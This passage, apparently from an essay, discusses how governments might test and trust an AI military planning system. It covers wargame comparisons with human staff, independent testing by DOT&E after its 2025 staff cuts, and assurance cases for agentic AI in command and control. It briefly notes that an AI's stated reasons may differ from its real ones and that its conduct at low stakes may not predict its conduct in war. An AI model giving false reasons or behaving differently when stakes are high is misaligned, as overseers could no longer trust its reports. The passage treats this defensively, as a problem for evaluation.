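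*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues the opposite, that AI is particularly valuable for supporting abduction. In its opening example, software detects that enemy vehicles are oddly spread out. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, and the software looks for signs of each. The example is invented, and people supply the explanations, so it doesn't refute Hunter and Bowen.

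An evaluator can test how well an AI explains strange events without first deciding what kind of logic it uses. In a wargame, the AI and a human staff would each see such an event, such as ships sinking far beyond the known range of enemy torpedoes, and list possible explanations before the umpire reveals the cause. If the AI lists the true cause as often as the staff does over many events, it matters little what kind of logic it used.

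Pfaff objects that a good record is not enough by itself, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a false pattern. He would add measures of how well people, software and data together fit the situation they face, including whether their decisions improve with feedback. These measures could help explain a poor result, but somebody still has to use results to show that headquarters with a better fit win more often.

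### The comparison with human generals

A common reply to doubters is that human generals have no better record. Governments have sent armies to war under commanders who had never led a campaign, without first requiring 29 straight wins. Refusing a better plan also harms people. If the AI's plans would win 70 per cent of the time and the staff's 60, a government that always refused the AI's plans would lose, on average, one more campaign in every ten.

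This reply is a good answer to anyone who would reject an AI strategist only because its record is short. It is a weaker reason for trusting the AI as much as a general, because governments have evidence about generals besides their records.

Superiors can question a general and reject a poorly reasoned plan. Suppose 40 per cent of a headquarters' draft plans are bad, and questioning removes half of the bad ones and 5 per cent of the good ones. Bad plans then make up 26 per cent of those that remain. An AI's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but an evaluator can change one fact at a time, as in a replay, and see how the plan changes. If the AI keeps its feint even when the enemy has no reserve to draw away, the feint must have some other purpose. This method reveals part of the AI's reasoning, though it may miss reasons that depend on several facts at once.

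The comparison between an AI and a general is weakest on motives. A general usually also wants the army to survive and the country to win. These motives are not perfectly reliable. Yamamoto's chief umpire reduced the damage to his side's carriers in the war games before Midway, and Luttwak gave the Senate a casualty forecast that he did not believe. But governments have long experience of ambition, fear and vanity in people, and know roughly what to watch for. They have little such experience with an AI, and its good conduct when little is at stake may not show how it will behave in a major war.

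Finally, a general who fails can lose a command or face a court-martial. Wilcox and Metcalf describe good staff officers as people who "own" a problem, as if its outcome would affect them personally. A government can retire an AI but cannot hold it accountable for the deaths its plan causes. The government can make an officer accountable for using the plan, though it would be unfair to blame that officer for reasoning nobody could examine. The officer can fairly be responsible for whether the checks took place and whether the evidence met the required standard.

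In the worked example's terms, these differences mean that a general starts with better odds than an AI. The US Army's success rate in choosing division commanders for Normandy was 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1. If an evaluator gives an untried AI odds of only 1 to 4 of being equally competent, it needs evidence with a combined ratio of 12 to reach the same odds. The four kinds of evidence in the example had a combined ratio of only 10.8.

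A plan should still have to meet a standard of evidence before it is executed, even if Lacey is right that the slower side will lose. If hesitation is that dangerous, the harm counted against waiting already includes that danger. Governments also limit what trusted generals can do alone. Nuclear-armed states, for example, generally reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for political leaders. A good record should not give an AI more authority than a trusted general has.

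### Fixing the criteria in advance

The evaluator should write down the pass marks, the simulations, the human baseline and the method for combining results before testing begins. Otherwise, the evaluator can easily find something the AI did well. If the evaluator tries five unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 23 per cent.

The government should decide in peacetime what figures to assign to the harm from defeat, catastrophe and delay. It may have good reason to change them in a crisis, but whoever does so should record the reason and sign it. Someone outside the command should keep the original figures so that nobody can quietly replace them.

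### Who runs the tests

The evaluators should not work for the command that wants the plan or the company that sells the system. Either could leave out bad results without falsifying anything. In the worked example, counting one omitted test with a ratio of 0.5 would lower the probability from 73 to 57 per cent, which is below the bar.

The United States has had an office for this kind of independent testing since 1983, when Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office's staff. In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he attributed the cuts to "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons.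 He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who said the decision was partly a response to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a missile defence programme.

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress published on 30 June, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff had to take on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the department stopped a support contract.

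The office has since regained some posts. A table in the GAO report lists 45 posts for January 2026, although it gives 89 for May 2025 instead of 126. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the department cancelled or merged some of them.

Congress responded by requiring the department to request enough money for the office to do its work. Two members of Congress said in a letter of 12 August 2026, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), that the audit showed the department was not meeting this requirement. They also objected to the removal of the office's annual reports from its website. POGO, a group that monitors government, reported that the office removed links to 25 years of reports on 30 July and that the Pentagon called this a security measure. The files themselves were still on the site on 17 August.

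The office might not oversee an AI strategist at all. The Pentagon buys some new systems through a faster route called middle-tier acquisition, and only 15 of roughly 110 such projects were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. A planning system bought this way could reach a headquarters with test results only from its vendor and its users. To prevent this, the government would need to put the system on the list by name and provide the office with staff who understand both AI and campaign planning.

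### Writing an assurance case

The evaluators should then set out their reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), engineers already write these for aircraft, railways, cars and medical systems. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the case begins with the overall claim that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope without unacceptable risk.

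Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, doubt that current tests can support such a broad claim about AI agents, which choose their own sources, use tools and remember earlier work. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, such as that the system behaves repeatably and that evidence about it stays current. AI agents weaken all eight. For example, an agent that stores memories can change from one week to the next without anyone updating it. The test results may still be accurate, but they no longer show how the system will behave in use.

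Richard and colleagues think narrower claims are still possible if the test methods mature. Developers could limit the missions an agent may take on, block forbidden actions while it runs, and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs. Testers could also judge the whole sequence of steps that led to an answer. For the river crossing, part of an assurance case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim | When the claim lapses |
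|---|---|---|---|
| The army has enough fuel | Logistics officers' calculations | The orders list every movement | Fuel stocks fall below the planned level |
| The AI plans consistently | 100 runs from the same briefing | The runs used the version and memory now in service | Either one changes |
| The plan cannot strike a nuclear-armed neighbour | Tests of software that blocks such orders | Every order passes through that software | Someone alters or bypasses it |
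| The plan beats the staff's | Wargames in a simulation the AI had never used | The simulated enemy reacts like the real one | The enemy changes its methods, or six months pass |

Reviewers can check the first three rows fairly directly. The last row matters most but has the weakest argument, because nobody can be sure how the real enemy will react. Writing the case this way keeps strong evidence about fuel from making the claim about the enemy look better supported than it is. A second team should write the best case against each claim, since people writing an assurance case may look mainly for evidence that supports it.

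Richard and colleagues also want evidence to have an expiry date and each remaining uncertainty to have an owner, so that a system may be used only while the evidence stays valid. For a campaign, an intelligence officer could own the last claim and have the authority to halt the crossing if the enemy reserve has not moved north by the third day.
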